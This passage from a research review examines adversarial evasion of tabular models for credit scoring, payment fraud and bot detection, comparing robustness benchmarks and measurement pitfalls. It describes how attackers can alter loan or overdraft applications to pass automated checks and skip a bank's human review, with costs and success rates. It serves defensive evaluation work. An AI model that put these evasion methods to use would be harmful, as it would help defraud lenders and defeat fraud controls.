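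Suppose the context contains one defaulted loan, whose similarity to Dana's row is 1.0, and one repaid loan, whose similarity is 0.6. The standard attention formula makes each weight proportional to exp(similarity), so the defaulted loan gets a weight of 0.60, which is also Dana's score. If small changes to her row move the similarities to 0.80 and 0.84, her score drops to 0.49. Because the score depends on her row's similarity to past loans, its gradient shows how to make her application look less like the defaulted loans and more like the repaid ones. Real models repeat this kind of comparison over many layers.

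To calculate the gradient exactly, an attacker needs the context as well as the network's weights. Djilani and colleagues gave their attacker both, and CAA cut the robust accuracy of TabPFNv2 on the loan data from 59.7% to 9.0%. They also tested attackers who had the same foundation model but had to supply their own context. These are the robust accuracies on the loan data:

| What the attacker has | TabPFNv2 | TabICL |
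|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| A tenth of the lender's context | 46.0% | 43.4% |
| 10,000 loans from the same training data | 32.6% | 27.9% |
| The lender's exact context | 9.2% | 10.1% |

Keeping the context secret would therefore help a lender, though an attacker with similar loans could still do considerable damage. Results for attackers with partial knowledge varied widely between runs. Secrecy helped TabPFNv2 much less on the intensive-care data, where its robust accuracy was 36.9% against an attacker with a tenth of the context and 30.8% against one with all of it.

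Tampering with the context is poisoning rather than evasion, but it shows how much influence a few rows can have. Nassiri and colleagues added an artificial marker to 10 of 2,000 context rows and labelled those rows harmless. TabPFN-2.5 then accepted 96% of hostile traffic that carried the marker, and TabICL accepted 99.7%. Foundation models are not necessarily more fragile in general, however. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 datasets under eight kinds of disturbance, some of which altered the context. TabPFN kept a higher average score under all eight, though one of the differences could have been due to chance.

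The attacker's distance budget made little difference to Djilani and colleagues' results. Robust accuracy fell somewhat when they raised the budget from 0.25 to 0.5, but doubling it again to 1.0 had almost no further effect on loans or phishing links. Robust accuracy kept falling only on the intensive-care data. Context size also had little effect in most cases. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 rows made TabPFNv2 slightly more robust on phishing links and intensive-care patients, but much less robust on loans. TabICL's robustness on loans barely changed.

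Running the search longer made the attack more successful, although allowing larger changes had not. On phishing links, both models lost more than half of their robust accuracy when MOEVA ran for 200 generations instead of 50. Some of the records that withstood the attack at a distance of 1.0 may therefore have been vulnerable to changes within that distance that the search hadn't found yet. A complete CAA run against a foundation model took about an hour on a graphics processor, and MOEVA used more than 90% of the computing resources.

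## How is robustness measured, and when does a test mislead?

In the last section, TabNet caught 96.1% of botnet records under one attack and none under another. Robust accuracy therefore depends on the test as well as the model, including how the attack handles domain constraints, which rows count towards the score, how extensively the attack searches and what data the model was trained on.

### A common test for deep tabular models

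Simonetto and colleagues built *Tabular Bench* to put many models through the same test. It has five datasets: Lending Club loans, botnet traffic, phishing links, intensive-care patients and malicious programs. They trained the five deep-learning designs described in the first section on real rows alone or on a mix of real rows and synthetic ones from one of six methods. They trained most versions both with and without adversarial training, which produced more than 200 models in total.

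The benchmark then runs CAA on each model, with a distance limit of 0.5, ten gradient steps and 100 generations of genetic search. CAA attacks only rows that belong to the class an attacker wants to escape and that the model originally classified correctly. If the attack produces an invalid record, the benchmark restores the original and counts the model's answer as correct.

The researchers also ran an attack that ignores domain constraints. It did no damage on the Lending Club loans, although one would expect its extra freedom to make it more damaging. Of the five undefended designs, STG had the lowest score under this attack (66.4%) but by far the highest under CAA (53.6%). RLN scored 68.3% under the unconstrained attack and 0.0% under CAA.

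The scoring rule probably explains this. An attack that ignores the instalment formula almost always produces records that violate it, and the benchmark counts each of these as a failed attack. The model's score then stays at its clean accuracy, even if the model is easy to fool.

Across the loan models with ordinary training, the correlation between robust accuracy under the unconstrained attack and under CAA, the constrained attack, was only 0.15, which could easily be due to chance. The unconstrained attack didn't change these models' accuracy, so 0.15 is also the correlation between clean accuracy and robustness to CAA. On the intensive-care data, however, the correlation between robust accuracy under the two attacks was 0.62, so Simonetto and colleagues are too broad in concluding that, under ordinary training, robustness to unconstrained attacks has no relation to robustness to valid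 ones. A researcher can't tell in advance whether the two will be correlated on a new dataset, so the unconstrained test can't replace the constrained one.

### Four ways to apply the rules

In *FraudBench*, Zeng and colleagues keep the data, model and budget the same and change only how the test handles the rules. They call each arrangement a protocol:

- Unconstrained: the attack ignores the rules, and every altered record counts.
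- Filtered: the attack is the same, but a checker afterwards rejects any record that breaks a rule.
- Repaired: the attack corrects the record after every step, for example by recalculating the instalment.
- Repaired and masked: the attack also leaves alone every column that an outsider couldn't influence, such as credit-bureau records.

The main experiment runs CAPGD for ten steps on an undefended neural network. The table shows how many predictions the attack flipped with a valid record, averaged over three training runs. Sparkov is a set of simulated card payments.

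| Dataset | Filtered | Repaired | Repaired and masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS payments | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov payments | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On the loans, the filter makes the network look almost impossible to fool. The unconstrained attack flipped thousands of predictions, but about 99.9% of the successful records broke a rule. The attack changes the amount, rate and instalment separately, so they are rarely consistent afterwards. A real applicant can't make this mistake, because the lender's website calculates the instalment. If Dana asks for $11,000, the website sets her instalment at $375.95. The filter therefore rejects simulated attacks for an error that the lender's software would have prevented.

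Recalculating the instalment after each step raises the count to 2,071.0, but about a quarter of the successful records are still invalid. They can break other rules, such as the one that open accounts may not exceed total accounts. With the mask, all of the altered records are valid, probably because it freezes the columns that these rules involve. The mask barely hinders the attacker because, as the second section explained, the loan network relies heavily on what borrowers state themselves.

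On the IEEE-CIS payments, the unconstrained attack turns categories into fractions, such as a card that is 90% Visa and 10% Mastercard, so no altered record is valid. The repair step restores a single category, which yields 93.7 valid flips. The mask cuts the number of flipped predictions, valid or not, from about 198 to 4.3, because the payment network relies mostly on columns that the institution controls. Whether a record is valid and whether the attacker can change the relevant columns are separate conditions, and a test that checks only one can overstate or understate robustness.

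*FraudBench* counts any changed prediction in a test set of about 26,800 loans, most of which the borrowers repaid, so the 2,832.3 is not the number of defaulters who would get a loan. Some of the changes presumably moved good borrowers from approval to rejection, which no applicant would want.

### The best model depends on the protocol

Zeng and colleagues also compared XGBoost, the neural network and a mixed ensemble, which averages the predictions of those two models and a logistic regression. They used Square Attack because it works on trees. They measured performance with PR-AUC, which summarises what share of flagged cases are real frauds or defaults as the cut-off varies. Random guessing scores about 0.20 on the loans and 0.035 on IEEE-CIS, the share of positive cases in each dataset.

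| Dataset | Unconstrained, best to worst | Filtered, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | neural network 0.109, mixed ensemble 0.063, XGBoost 0.037 | XGBoost 0.548, mixed ensemble 0.516, neural network 0.432 |
| Lending Club | XGBoost 0.179, mixed ensemble 0.139, neural network 0.121 | mixed ensemble 0.367, XGBoost 0.360, neural network 0.305 |
| Sparkov | XGBoost 0.109, mixed ensemble 0.074, neural network 0.003 | XGBoost 0.678, neural network 0.625, mixed ensemble 0.507 |

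The ranking reverses completely on IEEE-CIS, its top entry changes on Lending Club, and its bottom two swap places on Sparkov. The ranking stays the same on a fourth dataset, of card payments with anonymised columns, because that dataset has no rules to check.

A bank choosing a model shouldn't rely on either ranking. The unconstrained scores include records that can't exist, and the filtered scores are close to clean performance. The neural network's filtered scores on the three datasets are 0.432, 0.305 and 0.625, and its scores without an attack are 0.433, 0.308 and 0.626. In the CAPGD experiment, no IEEE-CIS record passed the filter, yet the network scored exactly its clean 0.433. The software evidently put the original records back, although the paper describes the filter as discarding invalid records. The filtered ranking therefore mostly reflects how well the models work without an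 attack.

Zeng and colleagues ran the repaired and masked attacks only with CAPGD, which needs gradients and so can't attack XGBoost. The ranking that would matter most, comparing XGBoost with the other models under these attacks, is therefore missing.

### A model that rejects everybody

Several studies measure robust accuracy only on the class that the attacker wants to escape. This is a reasonable measure of security, but a useless model can get a perfect score on it.

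Each row below is a confusion matrix for the 1,000 test loans from the first section, of which 200 defaulted. It counts the loans with each combination of outcome and decision. The attacked row assumes, as before, that 98 of the 140 defaulters the model had caught now evade it.

| Model | Defaulters rejected | Defaulters approved | Good borrowers rejected | Good borrowers approved | Accuracy on defaulters | MCC |
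|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no attack | 140 | 60 | 310 | 490 | 70% | 0.25 |
| Ordinary, attacked | 42 | 158 | 310 | 490 | 21% | −0.15 |
| Rejects everybody | 200 | 0 | 800 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

No change to an application can fool a model that rejects every application, so its robust accuracy is 100%. But a lender using it would make no loans and go out of business.

A model can have a robust accuracy of 100% and still misclassify most inputs. *Tabular Bench* reports this score for a TabNet model on the Lending Club data, after adversarial training with synthetic loans from the generator GOGGLE. The model's overall accuracy is 20.1%, the share of defaulters, because it predicts that everybody will default. A VIME model for botnet traffic, after ordinary training with synthetic rows from the generator CTGAN, also has a robust accuracy of 100%, but its overall accuracy is 0.7%.

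Simonetto and colleagues leave such collapsed models out of their main charts and list them in an appendix. Milder cases are harder to notice. An STG model with ordinary training has a robust accuracy of 95.3% on botnet traffic. Adding synthetic rows from the TVAE generator raises this to 96.1%, so the TVAE version ranks higher on a leaderboard sorted by robust accuracy. But the published precision and recall imply that the plain model raises about 7 false alarms on the test data, and the TVAE version about 6,000.

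A strict cut-off can have the same effect on loans. STG has a robust accuracy of 53.6% when trained on real loans only, and 59.5% when trained with synthetic loans from CTGAN. The CTGAN version rejects about 64% of all applicants, and the real-only version rejects 42%. The real-only version is harder to fool despite its lower robust accuracy. Of the defaulters each model catches before the attack, 19% evade the real-only version and 29% evade the CTGAN version.

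The last column of the table shows one way to expose the problem. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells:

MCC = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)],

where *a* and *b* are the defaulters rejected and approved, and *c* and *d* are the good borrowers rejected and approved. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. If a model gives everybody the same answer, the formula divides zero by zero, and the convention is to call the result 0. The attacked model scores below zero because it now approves 79% of defaulters but only 61% of good borrowers.

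A simpler remedy is to report a model's robust accuracy alongside the share of good customers it rejects. Better still, researchers can set every model's cut-off to reject the same share of good customers before attacking it. Overall accuracy doesn't help much, since a model that approves everybody is 80% accurate on these loans. Clean AUC doesn't help either, since the collapsed TabNet model still has an AUC of 0.683. It ranks borrowers tolerably well, and only its cut-off is useless.

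For fraud data, Zeng and colleagues recommend reporting five figures: PR-AUC before and after the attack, the share of altered records that are valid, the number of valid flips, and the share of flips that are valid. PR-AUC reflects false alarms, but it doesn't show performance at the cut-off a bank uses, so the confusion matrix is still worth reporting.

### Attacks that search too little

A weak attack can make a vulnerable model look robust. In tests by Simonetto and colleagues, the RLN loan model kept its full 68.3% accuracy under two older gradient attacks, LowProFool and CPGD, but the newer CAPGD attack cut it to 0.2%.

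Even CAA's results depend on its settings. The RLN botnet model in the last section looked robust after 100 generations of search but caught nothing after 1,000.

No single black-box attack is strongest on every dataset, either. On the anonymised card payments in *FraudBench*, XGBoost has a PR-AUC of 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump, about what random guessing would score. HopSkipJump may have made larger changes, because it tries to keep changes small but has no fixed limit on their size. On the security datasets discussed earlier, Square Attack was stronger.

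Sometimes the results show that an attack is faulty. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested five attacks on four types of model and 11 datasets. One of the attacks, BIM, is essentially PGD without the random start. Against a transformer on a physics dataset, its success rate fell from 100% to about 40% as the budget grew. The model's robustness can't explain this drop, because a larger budget still allows every smaller change.

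The attack overshot because its steps were too long. When He and colleagues cut the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the number of steps to 20, the drop in attack success disappeared. Testing only the largest budget would have made the model look more robust than it was. It is therefore worth testing several budgets and adding steps until the result stops changing. If a transfer attack beats a direct one, the direct attack is probably too weak as well.

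### Distance and plausibility

Anyone testing robustness also has to decide which changes are small enough to count. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, argue that the usual distance measures are meaningful only if every column is a number on the same scale, and that even then these measures ignore the relationships between columns.

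Suppose loan amounts and instalments have a correlation of 0.9, and we measure both in standard deviations from the average. One loan is 1 above average on both. Another is 1 above on the amount and 1 below on the instalment, which is a strange combination. Both are 1.41 from the average in a straight line. The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation *r* into account:

*d*² = (*a*² − 2*rab* + *b*²) / (1 − *r*²),

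where *a* and *b* are the two values. It gives 1.03 for the normal loan and 4.47 for the strange one. With two bell-shaped columns, only 5% of real records would be further out than 2.45.

He and colleagues use this distance to count outliers, alongside three other measures: the straight-line distance, the number of altered columns, and the size of each change relative to the column's usual spread. On Adult, a census dataset, and COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, nearly all of the records altered by PGD and two similar attacks were outliers. For DeepFool, which searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary, between 20% and 51% were outliers. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is also designed to keep changes small, the rate was at most 34%, but the attack often failed to fool the model. A low outlier rate is therefore not enough to judge an attack by, because an attack that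 hardly changes the records will produce few outliers even when it fails.

These rates are only a rough guide. The cut-off assumes that the data follow a bell curve, but category columns coded as zero or one do not. The paper's text describes the distance from the centre of the data, whereas its formula measures the distance from the original record. If the software follows the formula, an "outlier" is a record that has changed a lot.

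He and colleagues suggest that future work use Gower's distance, which scores the change in each column from 0 to 1 and averages the scores. In a numeric column, the score is the change divided by the column's range, and in a categorical column, any change scores 1. If Dana's income rises by 3% of its range, her loan's purpose changes, and the other six columns stay the same, the distance is (0.03 + 1)/8, or about 0.13. Gower's distance handles a mix of numeric and categorical columns sensibly, but it still doesn't measure whether the new record is believable.

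Itzhakev and colleagues try to measure directly how odd an altered record looks by comparing it with genuine records of the class the model now assigns to it. If Dana's new application is approved, they compare it with those of approved applicants, not all applicants. An income of $45,000 might be common overall but odd for an approved applicant with her debts. This method is more objective than asking an expert to read each record, but an honest applicant with an unusual history would also look odd.

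Dyrmishi and colleagues call a record feasible if it breaks no rule, and plausible if an expert would find it realistic. An applicant who reports a high salary and no job might pass every automatic check and still make a loan officer suspicious. Of the 53 papers in their review, 23 focus on feasibility and only one on plausibility.

How much a record's plausibility matters depends on whether anyone checks it. Many of the bots described earlier evaded detection with implausible records, so it makes sense to report results both with and without a plausibility requirement.

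### Columns that contain the answer

Finally, a test can mislead because of its data. Simonetto and colleagues warn that many prepared versions of the Lending Club data leak the outcome, which makes prediction trivial. Lending Club filled in some of the raw file's 151 columns after it had made the loan. A column for money recovered by debt collectors, for example, would be above zero only for borrowers who had stopped paying.

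Leaks distort a robustness test as well as the clean accuracy. Suppose a model relies almost entirely on the recoveries column, which is empty when somebody applies for a loan. If the test treats that column as immutable, changes to income or purpose make no difference, and the model looks both accurate and robust. If the test lets the attacker edit the column, one change flips every decision, and the model looks as if it has no robustness at all. Neither result applies to a real lender, who would have to rely on the little the model learned from other columns.

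For their own version of the Lending Club data, Simonetto and colleagues removed every column that would not have been available when the borrower applied, along with columns that were mostly redundant or had too many missing values. Their models reach an AUC of about 0.72, so a much higher figure on the same loans would be suspicious. However, they split the loans at random, so a model may train on loans made after the ones it is tested on. A lender can't do this, and splitting the loans by date would prevent it.

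## Which credit-scoring models resist evasion best without a defence?

Djilani and colleagues made the widest comparison on credit data, attacking nine undefended models trained on the same Lending Club loans. STG resisted the attacks far better than the others. The random forest came second, but it is probably less robust than that rank suggests, because records built to fool a different model evaded it much more often than the direct attack did.

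### Nine models, one set of loans

The attack was CAA, with the same settings as in *Tabular Bench*. Clean and robust accuracy in the table cover only the class under attack, loans that borrowers failed to repay. The last two columns are simple calculations from the published figures.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Caught defaulters who evade | Good borrowers rejected (no attack) |
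|---|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 66.0% | 52.6% | 20% | 36% |
| Random forest | 64.6% | 27.5% | 57% | 34% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% | 10.3% | 85% | 36% |
| TabICL | 59.6% | 10.2% | 83% | 30% |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% | 9.0% | 85% | 30% |
| TabTransformer | 70.2% | 5.6% | 92% | 39% |
| VIME | 67.1% | 2.8% | 96% | 37% |
| TabNet | 67.5% | 0.3% | over 99% | 35% |
| RLN | 68.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 37% |

Out of 1,000 defaulters, XGBoost rejects 679 before the attack and 103 after it. STG rejects 660 and then 526.

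STG rejects about the same share of good borrowers as XGBoost, so it doesn't look robust simply because it rejects nearly everybody. The two foundation models, TabICL and TabPFNv2, are more lenient than the rest, so the defaulters they catch may start closer to approval. With an equally strict cut-off, both models would probably rank a little higher.

Some gaps are too small to matter, such as the 0.1 points between XGBoost and TabICL, since XGBoost's result varied by about 0.7 points between runs of the attack. Those runs all attacked the same trained model, so they don't measure how much the result would change if a lender retrained it. Simonetto and colleagues had earlier found the same order among the five deep models, with STG at 53.6% and RLN at 0.0%. However, the clean accuracies on phishing links match to the decimal for all five designs, so both studies apparently attacked the same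 trained models, and the earlier result isn't independent confirmation.

The order below STG also changes with the data. On intensive-care records, STG is still first with a robust accuracy of 63.6%, RLN is second with 60.9%, and XGBoost (35.7%) does much better than the random forest (11.0%). STG also comes first on phishing links, with 56.9%, but its lead on both datasets is much smaller than on loans. Rankings in *FraudBench* changed even on the same data when the test handled invalid records differently.

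### Records built on another model

CAPGD, the gradient-based half of CAA, can't attack tree-based models, so CAA used only its genetic search against the random forest and XGBoost. Djilani and colleagues found that running this search for longer lowered the measured robustness of both models. The two models' scores in the table are therefore too high, though it doesn't show by how much.

A transfer attack gives a better idea of how well each model resists evasion. Djilani and colleagues took the loan records altered in the attack on each model and submitted them to the other eight. The next table shows each model's robust accuracy under the direct attack, under the records altered to fool three of the other models, and under whichever of the nine sets of records lowered its accuracy most.

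| Model attacked | Direct attack | Built on VIME | Built on RLN | Built on XGBoost | Lowest of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 52.6% | 62.1% | 63.7% | 63.8% | 52.6% |
| XGBoost | 10.3% | 10.2% | 11.8% | – | 10.2% |
| TabPFNv2 | 9.0% | 9.9% | 19.9% | 28.8% | 9.0% |
| TabICL | 10.2% | 8.8% | 22.6% | 29.7% | 8.8% |
| Random forest | 27.5% | 6.5% | 7.8% | 39.2% | 6.5% |
| TabTransformer | 5.6% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 51.1% | 5.6% |
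| VIME | 2.8% | – | 7.9% | 50.7% | 2.8% |
| TabNet | 0.3% | 9.3% | 5.5% | 37.0% | 0.3% |
| RLN | 0.0% | 7.6% | – | 30.3% | 0.0% |

Records built to fool VIME cut the random forest to 6.5%, 21 points below its result under direct attack. An attack designed for another model shouldn't beat one aimed at the forest itself, so the direct attack must have missed many records that would have worked. Ranked by the last column, the random forest drops from second place to fifth. Even 6.5% may overstate the forest's robustness, because VIME approved about a third of the defaulters from the start and CAA leaves such records unchanged. Some of the defaulters the forest still catches may therefore have submitted their original applications.

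The gradient half of CAA may explain why VIME's records work so well. On its own, it cut VIME to 3.6% and RLN to 0.2%, which was nearly all of CAA's effect on them, and these two models supplied the most damaging records for the random forest. A gradient attack can push many columns at once towards lower risk, and that direction will be largely the same for models trained on the same loans. The genetic search is also designed to keep each change small, so its records may stop just past the boundary of the model they were built on. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the gradient attack also accounted for most of CAA's effect on TabNet, and TabNet's records left the random forest at 28.1%.

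XGBoost's place in the ranking is more certain, because the best transferred records did no more damage than the direct attack. Under attack, it still misses about 85% of the defaulters it had caught. For these loans, a lender has no good reason to choose the random forest over XGBoost on grounds of robustness.

The same table weakens the case for keeping a foundation model's context secret. TabPFNv2 kept a robust accuracy of 32.6% against an attacker who ran the same model with a different set of loans drawn from the training data as context. Adversarial records built on VIME, which doesn't use the context, cut that to 9.9% and cut TabICL's robust accuracy to 8.8%. The attacker only has to train an ordinary neural network on similar loans. However, VIME was trained on the full training set of about 915,000 loans, from which Djilani and colleagues also drew the context. An attacker with fewer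 loans, or loans from another lender, might do worse.

STG was again the exception, scoring between 59.8% and 65.1% on records built on the other eight models, compared with 66.0% without an attack. Records built on TabTransformer damaged it most. Records built on STG also did little harm to the other models, which all stayed above 52%. This is unsurprising, because the attack on STG mostly failed and so produced few altered records.

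### Why does STG resist?

STG stands for stochastic gates. During training, it multiplies each column by a random gate between 0 and 1, and pays a penalty for keeping gates open:

penalty = *λ* × (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ),

where *p*ⱼ is the probability that column *j*'s gate is open and *λ* sets the price. The sum in brackets is the expected number of columns in use. A column that improves the predictions by less than its penalty ends up with a closed gate, and from then on its value has no effect on the score.

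This suggests an explanation. If the gates for income and purpose are closed, Dana can write whatever she likes in those fields and her score won't move. But using fewer columns isn't enough by itself. In a linear model, an attacker with a straight-line budget *ε* can change the total by at most

*ε* × √(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*ₖ²),

where the weights *w* belong to the columns that the attacker can change. With a budget of 0.5 and eight such columns, each with a weight of 1, the maximum is 1.41. Closing six of the eight gates halves it to 0.71. If training then doubles the two remaining weights to make up for the lost information, the maximum is back at 1.41.

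So the gates would help mainly if the open ones belong to columns that the borrower can't change. This is plausible on the Lending Club data. The attack treats 19 columns as immutable because Lending Club controls them, and the interest rate, which the lender sets, already reflects its view of the borrower's risk. A model that relied on such columns could predict default almost as well as the other models while leaving the attacker few ways to change its prediction.

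This is only a conjecture, since neither Djilani and colleagues nor Simonetto and colleagues test why STG resists. The other designs lend it little support, because RLN also produces very sparse networks and TabNet also selects columns, yet both fell to almost zero under attack. They do differ from STG, the only one of the three that uses the same selected columns for every row. RLN removes individual weights and can still use every column, while TabNet chooses columns separately for each row, so altering a row may change the choice. Still, TabNet's result shows that column selection does not protect a model in general.

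Misleading gradients, which made XGBoost look robust under ZOO, could also explain STG's results. If so, attacks that don't use gradients should succeed much more often, but in the tests by Simonetto and colleagues they did only slightly better. STG's robust accuracy on the loans was 55.5% under the gradient attack, 55.4% under the genetic search and 53.0% under the greedy search BF*. Running the genetic search for longer left the result of the combined attack near 53.6%. These results and those of the transfer attacks make a hidden weakness less likely, but only an exact method like the one for trees could rule it out, and nobody has run one on this model.

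A researcher could easily test this conjecture by listing the columns whose gates are open, counting how many of them a borrower can change, and training XGBoost on the same columns. If that XGBoost model also kept most of its detections, the choice of columns would be the cause, and a lender could use the same columns without adopting STG. If it lost most of them, as XGBoost usually does, the cause would have to be elsewhere in the network.

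It would be risky to assume that STG will be robust on another lender's data until someone tests it. Djilani and colleagues also trained the models on HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit lines, but they don't report an attack on the undefended STG model for this dataset. They did attack the two undefended foundation models, which did badly again. TabPFNv2 fell from 73.5% to 0.3%, and TabICL from 70.9% to 10.9%. STG also had the lowest AUC of the nine models on HELOC, at 0.727, while the other eight scored between 0.761 and 0.784. The gap is much smaller on the Lending Club loans, where STG has the lowest Matthews correlation coefficient at 0.244 and XGBoost has the highest at 0.261.

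### Logistic regression and the price of an attack

Kireev and colleagues tested logistic regression, XGBoost and TabNet using their greedy search with a budget in dollars. Djilani and colleagues didn't test logistic regression.

On HomeCredit, logistic regression did no better than chance even without an attack, so the results exclude it. Banks have long scored loans with logistic regression, so the failure probably comes more from this experiment's set-up than from the method. XGBoost and TabNet were both vulnerable. A successful attack earned between $400,000 and $600,000 on average, but nearly all of that is the loan itself, since the largest attack budget was $10,000. The attacker also had unusual freedom, because most of the columns could be changed.

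The comparison on IEEE-CIS includes all three models, although it concerns payment fraud rather than credit. Attackers could get close to 100% of the payments past TabNet, for an average profit of $125. Their success rate against logistic regression, the old scorecard method, was at least 50 percentage points lower. That does not by itself make logistic regression a safe choice, because its overall accuracy was only 62% on data where guessing scores 50%, compared with 83% for XGBoost and 77% for TabNet.

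The form of logistic regression may explain part of its resistance. The fraudster can change only the device, the e-mail domain and the card type, and each of these adds a fixed amount to the total *z*. Suppose the best choices lower *z* by 0.8. The model will then still flag any payment that starts above 0.8, which is a fraud score of 0.69. In TabNet, the effect of a new device can depend on everything else in the row, so no single limit holds for every payment. Kireev and colleagues don't test this explanation. The logistic regression may also be hard to fool because it learned little from the three columns, which would fit with its low accuracy.

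The attacks on payments were also cheap. With a budget of $10, the search succeeded on 45% of payments, averaged over the three models. A new card costs $20, so these attackers could afford only the device and the e-mail domain, which together cost 30 cents. A budget of $30 covers a new card, but it raised the success rate only to 57%.

TabNet's weakness is the most consistent finding across the two studies. Different researchers attacked it using different methods, data and limits on the attacker, and it failed almost completely both times. There is too little evidence to rank logistic regression. Niewzwaag and colleagues have since tested it on peer-to-peer loans, but that experiment belongs with the discussion of defences.

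### An attack on a bank's own model

All these results come from models that researchers trained on public data. Ghamizi and colleagues attacked the overdraft system described earlier, which BGL BNP Paribas had built for its own use. The system had processed more than 400,000 requests over 30 months. Its model is a random forest of 500 trees, each up to eight levels deep, with an AUC of 0.88 and 80% accuracy on requests it hadn't seen in training.

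The system approves requests automatically but sends rejections to an employee, who can overrule them. An attacker who turns a rejection into an approval therefore also avoids the only human check before the money leaves the account.

The attack, CoEvA2, is a genetic search and a forerunner of MOEVA. It needs the model's scores and a description of the columns, but not the trees themselves. Where MOEVA weighs its aims separately, CoEvA2 adds them into one number and tries to make it as small as possible:

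fitness = 2 × score + 1 × distance + 100 × (1 / overdraft amount) + 1,000 × penalty for broken rules.

The weights reflect the bank's priorities. A penalty of 0.01 adds 10 to the total, while lowering the model's score from 1 to 0 subtracts only 2, so the search satisfies the rules first. It typically did so within about 100 generations and reached a large overdraft within 200. It then used the rest of its 10,000 generations to look for a request that would be approved.

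Ghamizi and colleagues ran the search from 4,000 requests that the model had correctly rejected, which took about 24 days. They also ran versions without some of the aims to see which ones mattered. The table gives the share of requests for which each version found a suitable record.

| What the search tries to do | Obeys every rule | Flips the decision | Both | Both, with an overdraft above 1,000 |
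|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four aims | 58.9% | 27.1% | 17.2% | 8.45% |
| All except keeping changes small | 0% | 31.2% | 0% | 0% |
| All except a large overdraft | 100% | 18.8% | 18.8% | 0% |
| Only obeying the rules | 0% | 57.2% | 0% | 0% |

The success rate of 8.45% counts only overdrafts of more than 1,000 currency units, because the bank considered smaller ones irrelevant. Most other studies count any valid record that changes the decision, and by that standard the attack succeeded on 17% to 19% of the requests. The stricter figure is the better guide to the bank's losses, but it still means an attacker would need only about 12 rejected requests on average to find one that works. A single request often led to many different successful records, and the search found more than 13,000 in all.

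The search had to keep its changes small to succeed, even though nobody at the bank would measure them. Without that aim, it moved so far from the original request that it never returned to a valid one. Simpler methods also failed. Ghamizi and colleagues adapted an existing attack on decision trees to follow the rules as it ran. It flipped 26% of the decisions and produced valid records for 0.2% of the requests, but none of the valid records flipped a decision. They also tried the exact attack of Kantchelian and colleagues on HELOC, which has simpler rules and half as many columns as the bank's data. After 20 hours, it had found no valid records.

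The bank's forest looks more robust than the random forest in the Lending Club test, where the direct attack got 57% of the caught defaulters past the model. It may well be more robust, because an attacker can change only 16 of its 46 columns and it separates good requests from bad ones much better, with an AUC of 0.88 compared with 0.716. More of the rejected requests therefore probably start far from approval. But the two attacks also differ, so the gap in success rates doesn't measure the difference between the models.

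The Lending Club results also suggest that the bank's low figure of 8.45% is best read as a minimum. On Lending Club, a genetic search aimed directly at the forest missed at least a third of the defaulters who could have evaded it. The attack that got them through used gradients from a neural network while following the rules. Ghamizi and colleagues used gradients from a neural network trained to imitate the bank's model, but only in standard attacks that ignored the rules. CAPGD, which uses gradients and follows the rules, didn't exist in 2020.

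Ghamizi and colleagues then retrained the forest on 4,000 of the successful records, with correct labels. When they repeated the attack from 4,000 new requests, it never succeeded. They suggested running both the old and new models and treating a request as suspect if the old one approves it and the new one rejects it. But they tested the retrained model only against CoEvA2 and didn't report its accuracy on ordinary requests.

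## Which bot detectors resist evasion best without a defence?

On botnet traffic, STG and TabTransformer resisted evasion far better than the three other deep models in the main comparison, and TabNet failed completely. That comparison didn't attack any tree ensembles, so XGBoost can't be ranked against these models. For social-media accounts, the published results don't show which model is hardest to fool.

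### Automated accounts

Kireev and colleagues also ran their greedy search on TwitterBot, a dataset with 19 numeric columns, using the prices given earlier for likes, retweets, tweets and replies. The table shows the share of correctly classified accounts whose classification the search flipped, averaged over logistic regression, XGBoost and TabNet.

| Most the attacker may spend on one account | Successful attacks |
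|---|---|
| $1,000 | 80.2% |
| $10,000 | 85.4% |
| No limit | 87.0% |
| The account's gain, at $1 per follower | 21.6% |

Raising the budget from $1,000 to $10,000 increases the evasion rate by only five percentage points, so most accounts that can evade these detectors can do so for $1,000 or less.

Kireev and colleagues don't break these figures down by model, but the averages imply a minimum for each one. Without a spending limit, the three success rates add up to 261%. No rate can exceed 100%, so the attack must have worked on at least 61% of accounts against each model. With a $1,000 limit, the minimum is 41%.

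The last row limits each account's budget to a dollar per follower, so an account with 250 followers can spend $250, and the success rate falls to 21.6%. Comparison with the first row shows that at least 58% of the accounts could evade detection for $1,000 or less, but only by spending more than a dollar per follower. The detectors are just as easy to fool, but these attacks would lose money if a follower is worth a dollar. If a follower is worth less, which seems likely, even fewer attacks would be profitable. However, an operator who makes money by spreading a message may not care about followers, and for that operator the first row is the better guide.

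The prices are uncertain too. Kireev and colleagues price "likes per tweet", which is an average, at $0.025, but don't say whether this buys one like or raises the average by one. Raising the average by one takes ten likes for a new account with ten tweets, but 2,000 likes, or $50 at 2.5 cents each, for an account with 2,000 tweets. If they charged only 2.5 cents for the whole increase, they made attacks on established accounts far too cheap.

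The Twitter accounts come from a study published in 2017, and the prices date from 2023 at the latest. Language models can now write replies for almost nothing, so $2 for a change in replies is probably too high. Many detectors now also analyse the posts themselves and the links between accounts, which these 19 columns don't capture. The experiment is therefore evidence about simple detectors that count activity. Even for those, the choice of columns may matter more than the choice of model, since leaving out every column an attacker could change barely lowered accuracy.

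### Five deep models on botnet traffic

A botnet's hijacked computers have to keep doing their job, such as sending spam or clicking on advertisements, so researchers usually assume that the operator can add traffic but can't remove connections.

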